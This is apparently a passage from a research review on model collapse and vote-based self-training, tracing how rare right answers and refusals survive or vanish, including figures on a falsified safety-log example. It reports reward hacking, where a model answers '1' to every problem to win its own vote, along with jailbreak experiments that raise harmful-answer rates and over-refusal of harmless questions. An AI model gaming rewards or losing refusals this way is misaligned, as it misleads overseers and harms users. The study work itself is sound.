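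Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, treat the loss of a rare word from a text model as irreversible. They argue that an image generator never truly loses an output, because it works in a nearly continuous space of pixel combinations. Whole answers from a language model probably fall between these two cases, since the model can lose one wording of a refusal and still refuse in other words.

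### Replacing old data, accumulating it, or adding fresh data

The bag model assumes that each generation's data completely replaces the last. Riis shows that if the developer regenerates only a random share α of the data each time, the variance per generation falls to about α(2 − α) times its value under full replacement. Regenerating half of the data still produces 75% as much variance. The chance of eventual loss remains 1 − p for any α above zero, because the answers that survive one round may not survive the next. Similarly, when Seddik and colleagues simulated training on a moving window of recent models, a longer window delayed total collapse but did not prevent it.

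In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared data replacement with accumulation, in which every generation trains on the original data and all the synthetic data so far. They analysed a chain of linear models, each fitted to noisy outputs of the one before.

Under replacement, each generation adds a similar amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, the i-th batch makes up about 1/i of the pool, and its noise adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

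A larger training set alone does not explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a developer who discards the old data but generates a new synthetic set as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The contributions then add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose the original pool has 100 answers, one of them a refusal, and each generation adds 100 more, sampled at the pool's current refusal frequency. After ten generations, the standard deviation of that frequency is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 if each generation replaced the last. The frequency never reaches zero because the original refusal stays in the pool, though its share may become very small.

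Experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues with small language models and a generator of molecular structures agreed with the theory, with error rising under replacement but not under accumulation. For a generator of face images, error rose under both, though much more slowly under accumulation. The faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the generator no longer seemed to produce minor details such as glasses and accessories. Accumulation can therefore prevent general breakdown while rare features still disappear.

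*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can also add so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained on real data alone. Seddik and colleagues studied a developer who mixes the original data with output from the latest model only. They proved that the drift from the first model then stays within a limit that does not depend on the number of generations. But their formula guarantees a small drift only when there is exponentially less synthetic data than real data. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so larger amounts may also be safe.

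Adding fresh real data in each round changes the long-run result, even if the old data are discarded. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that without fresh data the distribution collapses onto a single output. With any share of fresh data, however small, the distribution's long-run average matches the distribution of the fresh source, though individual generations vary more than samples taken directly from the source would.

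Despite that average, a behaviour can be absent for many generations. Suppose each generation has 100 answers, and 10% of them come from the fresh source, which refuses 1% of the time. The long-run average refusal rate is 1%, but the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points. Once refusals have disappeared, each new generation has only about a 10% chance of bringing them back. A user of one particular model does not benefit from the average over all its successors.

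Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens earlier results for linear regression and for fitting a normal distribution, so that they describe almost every individual run rather than only the average. Collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them. The distinction between averages and single runs matters for the refusal, because its expected frequency stays at 1% forever even though 99% of individual runs end at zero.

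The most general guarantee comes from Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*. In their setting, each round adds fresh real data and new synthetic data, and the developer keeps everything. Let r describe how fast the learning method improves on clean data, so that its error with n examples is at most proportional to n⁻ʳ, and let α now be the share of real data in each round. After t rounds the error is at most proportional to

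t^(−min(r, α)),

apart from a logarithmic factor when r and α are equal. The model therefore converges to the distribution of the real data, but scarce real data can make this very slow. If r is 0.5 and 60% of each round's data are real, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. If only 10% are real, it takes about a thousand times as many.

This guarantee is less useful for rare refusals because the error is a distance between whole distributions. A model that loses a 1% behaviour may move by only 0.01 on a common scale from zero to one. The theorem implies that such losses eventually become impossible, but it doesn't give the number of rounds this takes.

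The fresh data must also contain the behaviour. Wang, Niu and Li prove that if the real data come from a biased source, the model converges to the biased distribution. Developers often teach refusals with purpose-made examples, which ordinary human writing may not contain. Repeatedly adding fresh web text could then restore rare words and facts while gradually making refusals rarer.

Two other results from 2026 show that the share of synthetic data does not by itself determine the outcome. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a model that repeatedly estimates a normal distribution from accumulated data. It gives an explicit condition on how much of each new batch may come from the current model. If the condition is met, the estimates converge to the true distribution even as the share of real data approaches zero.

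*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. Collapse in these networks spreads from unstable sources, so a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learns only from stable sources.

All these theorems depend on assumptions about how models learn. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified: a finite sample, a model too limited to represent the data, and a training procedure that fails to find the best fit. The bag model includes only the first. Unlike sampling error, the other two can bias every generation in the same direction.

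Biased sampling can have the same effect. Yoon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on its own images. Quality deteriorated under every condition they tried, even when they kept all the earlier images or mixed in 90% real ones. The most influential factor was a setting that controls how strongly the image follows the prompt. They explain that using an extreme setting is like breeding only from animals at one end of the range, which shifts the average.

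Sampling from a language model at a low temperature is a similar form of selection. If one token decides between refusing and complying, and refusing has a probability of 1%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 cuts that probability to about 0.01%. The expected frequency is then not constant, so the results for unbiased copying no longer apply.

### The dispute over "model collapse"

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that keeps growing, so a model whose error doubles and then levels off has not collapsed by their definition.

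Of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found, three concern average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's outputs, which may lose nearly all variety, lose or blend whole categories, lose rare cases, or include things that never occurred in the real data. The last concerns how much a model improves with more data.

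Schaeffer and colleagues give an example in which two teams read the same graph differently. The error score of an image generator trained on its own output roughly doubled by the fifth round, then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

Another example shows how one number can conflate separate failures. If a developer repeatedly fits a normal distribution to samples from the previous fit, its spread shrinks towards zero and the rare cases disappear, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this distance grows because the average drifts away from its starting point, not because the rare cases are lost.

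Average error is a poor measure of whether a model has lost rare refusals. If requests to falsify a safety record make up one prompt in a million, a model that starts complying with all of them changes its behaviour on only a millionth of its prompts. A theorem that bounds average error may still hold when this happens. Similarly, a proof that rare cases disappear under full replacement doesn't show that a model will become useless.

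### Forecasting the loss of a rare case

The theorems describe long-run behaviour or give bounds, but a developer may want to know the risk over the next few generations. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, estimate that risk without running the full chain of models for every setting.

The researchers train each model on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are real and the rest come from the previous model. They sometimes add random noise to the synthetic examples. They define a rare category and, within it, a core of typical members. They count a chain of models as failed if, after six rounds, the model produces core examples at less than half their original rate.

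The forecast has two parts. The first is the probability of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set, which can be calculated exactly from the current model's output frequencies, much as in the bag model. The second is how a particular kind of model responds to such a training set. There is no general formula for this response, so Zhang and colleagues measure it. They run a few short pilot chains, use the outputs to build training sets with known numbers of rare examples, train a new model on each, and record what it produces. Together, the two parts give the probability of moving from any number of rare examples to any other in one round. Applying these probabilities six times gives the risk of failure.

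The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the chains that tested them. On artificial two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of model. In one setting with a DDPM, a common type of image-generation model, the forecast risk was 25.6% and the observed risk was 26.4%.

The tenth kind, a standard version of the DDIM method, had an average error of 16.4 points. Outliers built up in its outputs with each generation, until they made up 47% of the rare category. Measurements of single generations did not capture this build-up. A modified version that prevented the outliers reduced the error to 4.9 points. This type of forecast is therefore reliable only if models respond to their training data in much the same way across generations.

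Zhang and colleagues also tested small pictures of clothing, in which T-shirts were the common category and bags made up 20%. In one noisy setting, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier labelled as bags, while making real bags less typical. A count of refusals could mislead in the same way if mistaken refusals replaced principled ones.

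The clothing experiment also tested the assumption that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, which the refusal arithmetic above relies on. In all four settings, a forecast based on that assumption underestimated the risk. In one, it gave 21% when the observed risk was 35%, while the forecast based on measured responses gave 34.6%. These were small image models, and language models may behave differently. But the result is a reason not to assume that a neural network's ability to generalise will always make it lose rare cases more slowly than the bag model predicts.

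## Experiments on checkable problems: when the minority answer is right

Mathematics is the best test of whether voting removes right answers, because the experimenter knows the answer to every problem and can keep it out of training. A program can also read the final number from each attempt, so it is usually clear which answers count as the same. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that correct answers are not always the most frequent, especially in complex reasoning. Hard problems therefore provide many cases where the minority is right.

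Most of the experiments use the same few problem sets. AMC (83 problems) and AIME (30 harder problems a year) come from American school competitions. MATH-500 has 500 problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.

### Measuring rare right answers

Researchers report two scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, averaged over all problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

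Suppose one model solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in half of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 50% and the second 99.9%. Training that turned the second model into the first would remove every right answer to half the problems without changing pass@1.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* introduced the standard form of training on votes, using the loop of sampling, voting, rewarding agreement and updating described earlier. For each problem, the procedure samples 64 attempts for the vote and trains the model on 32 of them. It makes repeated passes through the collection (80 for AIME 2024) and takes a new vote each time.

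Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% pass@1 on AIME 2024. Its average over AIME, AMC, MATH-500 and GPQA rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its GPQA score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, the voted rewards worked nearly as well as rewards based on the true answers.

The trained model's single attempts were also more accurate than the original model's majority vote, by more than 20 percentage points for a smaller Qwen model on AMC. This can only happen if the model learns to solve some problems on which the first vote was wrong, so training can sometimes recover a correct answer that lost the first vote.

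Some of the improvement may have come from finishing within the token limit. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the original model had probably been reaching it on problems it could solve.

The training worked even when many of the votes were wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. If the true answer is 3 and the vote picks 2, an attempt that answers 5 gets a reward of zero, as it would have with the correct label. *TTRL* calls this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total, so most attempts matched neither the pseudo-label nor the true answer.

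But the remaining errors affect correct minority answers. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every correct attempt gets a reward of zero, and every attempt with the wrong answer that won the vote gets a reward of one. Rewards can therefore be 92% accurate even if training suppresses all the right answers to most of the problems.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested longer training on larger collections of problems and scored the models on problems that were not in the training data. It compared voted rewards with rewards based on the true answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two kinds of reward worked about equally well when the training problems came from past AIME competitions or from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 was drawn.

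On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, training on voted rewards at first improved accuracy about as fast as training on true answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at roughly double the original model's level and three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, just as the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. By 1,200 updates, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

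That behaviour earns a perfect reward, because if every attempt at every problem ends in 1, then 1 always wins the vote and every attempt matches it. The study argues that giving the same response to every question is an optimal solution under this kind of reward, so a model will tend to find it if doing so is easier than learning to solve the problems.

This failure differs from the loss of a minority answer to one question because the model abandoned right answers that had been winning their votes as well as those that had been losing. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO but not on MATH. However, the first model did collapse on MATH when trained for more than two passes.

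Training on fixed voted labels from the original model gave similar accuracy without the collapse, so taking new votes from the changing model seems to be part of the problem. Difficulty also matters, as there was no collapse within the same training budget on the easiest third of DAPO. There was also no collapse when the model trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. In that case, it soon settled on one answer to each problem, so all attempts got the same reward and the training had nothing left to reinforce.

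Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of voted pseudo-labels, give a clearer example of agreement on wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, but the pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong and accuracy fell to zero. The run shows that growing agreement is not evidence of growing accuracy. Because the model began with a pass@1 of only 0.8%, the run provides little evidence about how many right answers such training destroys.

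Ordinary test-time reinforcement learning caused a larger loss on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, cutting the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark that Wang and colleagues tested, this training raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. They scored each model at the end of a fixed training period rather than at its best point. This is fairer because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

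One proposed remedy is to reward an answer only when agreement on it is strong, because a weak vote can amplify noise, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) argues. In the AIME 2025 run, however, agreement became strong and the answers were still wrong.

### Following each problem through training

A model's average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on some problems falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses by tracking how often three small models solved each AIME 2025 and MATH-500 problem during training.

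They counted a problem as degraded if the model at first solved it in at least half of its attempts and this share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They counted it as learned if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Across the three models, 44.5% of problems were reliably solved throughout, 21.6% were degraded and only 0.7% were learned, a ratio of 31 degraded problems to each learned one.

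The three models had very different results on MATH-500:

| Model | Degraded | Learned | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Llama accounts for nearly four-fifths of the degraded problems in this table. Qwen3-4B was almost unaffected, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the 74.4% of problems it solved reliably at the start. For those problems the majority answer was right, and the vote reinforced it.

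For Llama, Lin and colleagues also measured how often the right answer won the vote. On the MATH-500 problems that ended up degraded or had been wrong all along, it won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. They call the early period the "extinction window", and describe three phases:

- **Competition.** The right answer and a plausible wrong one both have substantial support, and the winner changes from one vote to the next.
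- **Suppression.** Each time the wrong answer wins, the update makes the right answer less probable.
- **Lock-in.** The wrong answer wins every vote, and the right one hardly ever appears in a sample.

In Llama's MATH-500 run, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the winning answers were still changing and 3.3% once the winning answers had stopped changing. Problems that became degraded rarely recovered.

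The decline from 58% is partly due to the researchers including only problems that ended badly. It is still puzzling, because the right answer was often ahead at first, and in the simplest theory of many small updates, an answer that starts well ahead keeps winning. The decline may occur because all the problems share one network, so an update for one can change the answers to another. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that training on hard problems erodes performance on easier ones.

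There are two reasons to doubt the 31-to-one ratio as a measure of harm against benefit. First, the definitions count losses more readily than gains. A problem that goes from 50% to 29% counts as degraded, but one that goes from 20% to 90% does not count as learned, because it started above 15%, and is instead classed as "no significant change". Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 36 percentage points while only 0.4% of its problems counted as learned, so nearly all of its improvement must have come from problems outside the learned category.

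The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile. Its degraded problems lost 63 percentage points on average, so the model's final accuracy on them can have averaged at most 37%. Even if every other category did as well as its definition allows, overall accuracy could not exceed about 45%, but the reported figure is 52.1%. The two results may come from different samples or measures. This discrepancy makes it uncertain whether more than half of the problems got worse while the average improved.

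Wang and colleagues found much smaller losses with the same Llama model on the same benchmark. They listed the problems that the original model's majority vote solved, trained the model on votes with a related method, and checked how many it still solved. It still solved about 90% of them, as well as some that the original vote had missed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct still solved nearly all the problems on its own list. The two studies are good evidence that training on votes can make weaker models lose right answers, but their estimates of how many differ widely.

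### Solving problems the model had never solved

The strongest evidence against a general loss of rare right answers comes from CANON, a method that combines a vote with self-distillation (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*). The model makes 32 attempts at a problem. A program finds the most frequent answer and, from the attempts that reach it, picks the one with the highest average token probability under the model. The program then gives this attempt, labelled as a correct solution, to a frozen copy of the model, which acts as the teacher. The teacher predicts the next token at every position in all 32 attempts, and the model being trained, the student, learns to match those predictions without access to the solution.

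An attempt with a minority answer therefore gets a reward of zero but also feedback from the teacher's probabilities, which show where it departs from the majority's reasoning. When the researchers left such attempts out of training, final accuracy on AMC was 3.5 percentage points lower, so the attempts were useful, but as material for correction rather than as rival answers.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, CANON raised pass@1 on AMC from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% for test-time reinforcement learning. Majority-vote accuracy also rose, from 83.1% to 85.5%. It probably would not have risen if training had only made the model repeat its existing majority answers more often.

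Pass@32 rose too. The original model failed all 32 attempts at 12 of the 83 AMC problems. The trained model solved four of these, and all of the other 71, at least once. On AIME 2025, pass@32 rose from 46.7% to 63.3%.

The original model may have been able to solve some of the problems it "never solved in 32 attempts". If it had a 1% chance on each attempt, it would fail all 32 about 72% of the time. The new solutions may therefore have been rare ones that training made more common. In a separate check, Gkountouras and colleagues found ten AMC problems that the original model had failed in two independent sets of 32 attempts. After training, right answers to these problems were still rare, at 2.5% of attempts, but they had become more frequent rather than disappearing.

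Coverage did not grow like this on GPQA. Fifteen questions went from no right answers in 32 attempts to at least one, and 16 went the other way. Some of these changes will be sampling noise, since a rare right answer can appear in one set of attempts and not in the next.

Gkountouras and colleagues also sorted results from three models by the state of the original vote. There were 1,493 cases, each a pairing of one model with one problem:

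| Original majority answer | Cases | Average change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with under half of the votes | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, with under half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 points |

Training helped most where the right answer was the most common one but did not have a majority. It did harm on average only where most attempts agreed on a wrong answer, which happened in fewer than 3% of cases. The average loss in those cases was small partly because the right answer had at most half of the votes to lose.

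The most encouraging result for minority answers comes from the 338 cases where the leading answer was wrong and had weak support. Accuracy rose slightly in these cases, even though the right answer trailed or was absent. This may be partly because a solution with a wrong final answer can contain useful steps. Showing the teacher a solution to a different problem also raised AMC accuracy, to 69.9%, while a placeholder with no content left it almost unchanged at 66.6%.

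That last result rules out one worry about experiments of this kind. Gkountouras and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved greatly at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, so an improvement in a Qwen model does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the vote. Here the content of the solutions mattered, and the method also improved models from three other families.

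Comparing voted solutions with verified ones helps to measure how much wrong votes lowered accuracy. When the teacher saw solutions known to be correct, accuracy on AMC was 76.9%, almost the same as with voted solutions. On GPQA it was 62.5%, compared with 54.6% with voted solutions.

CANON's results also depend on stopping early, after a single pass over the problems. On AMC, a second round with new votes brought pass@1 to 77.4%, and a third brought it back to 76.4%. The second round also reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in a fresh set of 64 attempts (pass@64) from 94.0% to 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the original model. In a test on other problems, with a teacher that changed along with the student, training broke down within five updates and accuracy fell to zero.

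### Several right answers

The problems so far have each had one right answer. Many tasks have several, and a model can stop producing some of them without ever giving a wrong one. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) examined this in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, using a form of self-distillation in which the teacher receives one of the student's own correct attempts as a demonstration. A checker confirms that the demonstration is correct, so any loss of right answers is not due to a mistaken vote.

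Ideal reward training with a KL penalty leaves the ratio between two equally rewarded answers unchanged, as the formula for the vote as a reward showed. Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for self-distillation. Let old(y) be the original model's probability of a solution y, and old(y | d) its probability after the model has seen a demonstration d. Define

a(y) = the average over demonstrations of log(old(y | d)/old(y)).

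This measures how much a typical demonstration raises or lowers the probability of y. If the teacher is the original model plus a demonstration, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best possible student gives y a probability proportional to

old(y) × exp(a(y)/(1 + β)).

For two correct solutions y₁ and y₂, it follows that

new(y₁)/new(y₂) = old(y₁)/old(y₂) × exp((a(y₁) − a(y₂))/(1 + β)).

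The ratio stays the same only if the demonstrations favour both solutions equally. But the demonstrations come from the student's own correct attempts, so most use the method that is already common. A demonstration also tends to make similar solutions more probable. The common method therefore usually has the higher value of a, and its lead grows.

As an invented example, suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 40% of the time, always correctly, and that seeing a demonstration multiplies the odds of using the same method by four. With β at zero, the ratio of algebra to geometry goes from 1.5 to 1.5 × 4^(0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.98, so algebra rises to 66%. If the developer repeats the process, each time using the new model as teacher and its attempts as new demonstrations, algebra rises to 76%, 86% and then 95%. Geometry falls to 5%, even though both methods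 always give the correct answer.

A stronger penalty slows this process but does not reverse it. With β at 1, the first round would take algebra to 63%. Under the same formula, demonstrations that mostly used geometry would favour geometry, so the common method has no special protection.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrate the repeated process with a simulation. A model chooses among 100 actions in four equal regions, and only the first and third earn a reward. The starting model slightly favours one of these two. Reward training kept both rewarded regions with any KL penalty above zero, while self-distillation collapsed onto the favoured one at every penalty they tried. They built the simulated teacher to raise the probability of actions close to the demonstration, so the simulation shows what follows from that assumption but is not independent evidence that language models behave this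 way.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. Each graph had a central starting point and several chains of named items, such as a chain of birds and a chain of fruits. More than one chain led to the target. In the training graphs, some of the correct paths had 11 items and others had 15, so the model could succeed by always taking a short one.

Self-distillation had a good pass@1 on new graphs of the same kind, and the best of the methods tested on larger graphs. But its pass@k hardly rose with more attempts, because the attempts kept using the same kinds of path. In 64 attempts at each graph, it used fewer kinds of chain than any other method. A further test removed a link from the chains that led to one of the two targets, leaving fewer correct paths. The self-distilled model solved none of these graphs.

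This is strong evidence that losing alternative solutions does practical harm, which became visible only when the usual solutions stopped working. The result held over three training runs, but with only one small model. On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again had a better average pass@1 than reward training, but its advantage again shrank with more attempts because its pass@k curve flattened quickly.

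Reward training also produced relatively few kinds of chain. Nicolicioiu and colleagues agree that real reward training concentrates on fewer solutions, even though the ideal version would not. They claim that self-distillation adds a second pressure towards fewer solutions, which would remain even if the training were perfect.

These flat curves seem to conflict with CANON, which also uses self-distillation but raised pass@32 on the mathematics collections. The length of training may explain much of the difference. CANON's teacher is fixed and its student makes a single pass, while the graph model trained for 1,000 updates, with new demonstrations throughout and a teacher that was updated to follow the student. CANON's pass@64 fell after a second round, which fits this explanation. The studies also measured different things. CANON's scores count a problem as solved if the final number is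 right, so they would not show the loss of geometry in the example above.

### From sums to dispositions

The engineer's request for a false log entry differs from a competition problem in ways that affect how far these results carry over. First, the lucky hit depends on wrong answers differing from one another, which they can't do if a developer labels responses only as "refused" or "complied". In the earlier example of 14 false entries and six refusals, all 20 rewards would be reversed. Test-time reinforcement learning worked on AIME even though 63% of its pseudo-labels were wrong, but there is no reason to expect it to tolerate as many errors with only two labels.

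Pass@k also has a different meaning for refusals than for mathematics, where one right answer in 64 attempts is valuable if a checker can pick it out. A model that refuses to write a false log entry once in 64 attempts writes it the other 63 times, so the refusal barely helps the workers who rely on the log. A rare refusal is still useful to a developer who wants to strengthen it later, because training can only reinforce responses that appear in the sample.

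A model that fails a problem may lack the necessary skill, which it can learn from other problems. CANON's training on AMC, for example, raised accuracy on GPQA from 43.9% to 48.9%. A model that declines six times in 20 can already decline, so training changes how often it does. Training on other requests could raise or lower that frequency, depending on whether it mainly rewards caution or doing as the user asks. Only experiments that apply the same training to refusals can measure this effect.

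The finding that stronger models lose little may not apply to other behaviours either. Most of the models here have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones, and within this range the models that were better at maths lost less because their majority answers were more often right. Greater skill makes correct answers to maths problems more common, but it doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to refuse to falsify a safety record. A more capable model could be just as willing to write the false entry, and do so more consistently.

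## Experiments on refusals and faults under voting and consistency training

Khattar and colleagues trained five small models on mathematics mixed with harmful requests, using a majority-vote reward, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers before and after.

### Harmful requests in a majority-vote run

Two of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family, and they had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from three public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model do something it would normally refuse. Each run added 60 harmful requests from one collection for every 100 AMC problems. One of the collections, Llama artifacts, targets Llama 3 8B in particular.

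Training lasted 250 steps, with a vote among 64 answers to each prompt and no KL penalty. Llama Guard 3, an AI classifier, classified each model's answers to held-out prompts from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of answers classified as harmful before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
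| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

In 12 of the 15 combinations, most answers were harmless to begin with. Harmful answers then became rarer in 11 of these and stayed at 1% in the other, as the theory of voting predicts.

The other three combinations are more informative because the model complied most of the time, so a vote should have made it comply more. Harmful answers rose from 82% to 94% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, hardly changed in Llama 3 8B, and fell from 74% to zero in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Refusal was apparently the minority behaviour in that last model, yet it became the dominant one. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the training reinforces whichever behaviour dominates, but only one of these three cases clearly fits.

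The percentages are averages over many prompts, but each vote concerns a single prompt, so the averages are consistent with two explanations of how refusals win votes. A model that gives harmful answers 74% of the time might always comply with 74 out of 100 prompts and always refuse the other 26. Refusals would then win outright on those 26 prompts, and training on them could spread refusal to the rest. Alternatively, refusals might be in the minority on every prompt but win because the compliant answers split the vote.

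The classifier also counted harmful answers, not refusals, so it would have treated an incoherent reply as harmless. Incoherence probably does not fully explain the fall to zero, because the same model's AMC accuracy rose from 8.0% to 13.3% during training.

The 74-point fall is far too large to be explained by discrepancies in the reported figures, but smaller changes are less certain. Before any training, Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to 18% of the Llama artifacts prompts in the table of results above, but to none in the paper's table for training on mathematics alone. The two tables may use different prompts. The 12-point rise in Qwen2.5 1.5B is smaller than this discrepancy, and the paper's text gives that model's starting rate as 78%, not 82%.

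Training on mathematics alone changed the rate of harmful answers by at most six points in 14 of 15 combinations. The large changes therefore came mainly from adding the harmful requests.

### Why a minority refusal might win

Khattar and colleagues suggest that their training program favoured refusals with stock endings because it labelled each answer by its final token. They also tested a rule that gave no reward when the winning label was not a number. For Qwen2.5 0.5B with JailbreakV-28k prompts, this rule removed both the fall in harmful answers and the loss of mathematical accuracy. The votes on harmful requests therefore caused both changes, but the result doesn't show that shared endings decided those votes.

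Another of their tests fits the explanation less well. The program gave the same empty label to every answer without a number, so a refusal and a compliant answer could count as identical. This should have removed the advantage refusals got from their stock endings, yet in preliminary runs the rate of harmful answers fell even further, though not for every model and collection. Compliant answers may contain numbers more often, such as in lists of steps, which would have kept them out of the winning group. The labelling method clearly matters, but the role of stock endings remains a plausible guess.

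There is independent evidence that refusals are more uniform. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured how widely a model spreads its probability at each token of an answer. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible next token v,

which is low when a few tokens take nearly all the probability. They averaged it over each answer to 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four small models. The averages for safe answers were between 0.48 and 0.91, depending on the model, and those for harmful answers between 1.02 and 1.41.

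Shen and colleagues then used low entropy as the reward, with no vote and no labels. The share of jailbreak attempts that Llama 3.1 8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. When they reversed the reward, the share fell to 72.1%, and random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%.

They describe the result as evidence that models "know" when to refuse, but their explanation is more modest. They say safety training makes a model practise a limited set of refusal patterns, which concentrates its probability on them. If so, low entropy is a sign of practice and not necessarily of good judgement. Training also had to be stopped in time, because with further training the model occasionally refused harmless questions.

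Uniform wording can itself cause needless refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on 256 to 2,048 examples of stock refusal statements, reasons for refusing, or both. The models trained only on reasons refused harmless requests less often at every training-set size.

The advantage of stock endings may be smaller in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected answers to 200 harmful prompts from 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Most of the models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, and refusals often offered or provided a safer alternative. A refusal that ends with a specific alternative is less likely to match other refusals word for word. Compliant answers could even gain the advantage, as in the earlier example where the false log entries were identical but each refusal was worded differently.

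A rising refusal rate can also hide the fact that a model has stopped explaining its refusals. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the rate does not show whether a model has become more likely to refuse in general or more likely to produce a particular sentence. One model in that study used the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that," for every flat refusal it gave to 250 harmless prompts. If voting had the same effect on the model at the chemical plant, it might decline more often but no longer tell the engineer why.

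### Ordinary instructions and the cost to mathematics

Refusals can also weaken when the training data contain no harmful requests at all. Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and tested the models on JailbreakV-28k again. Harmful answers became more frequent in all five models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
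| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 3% |

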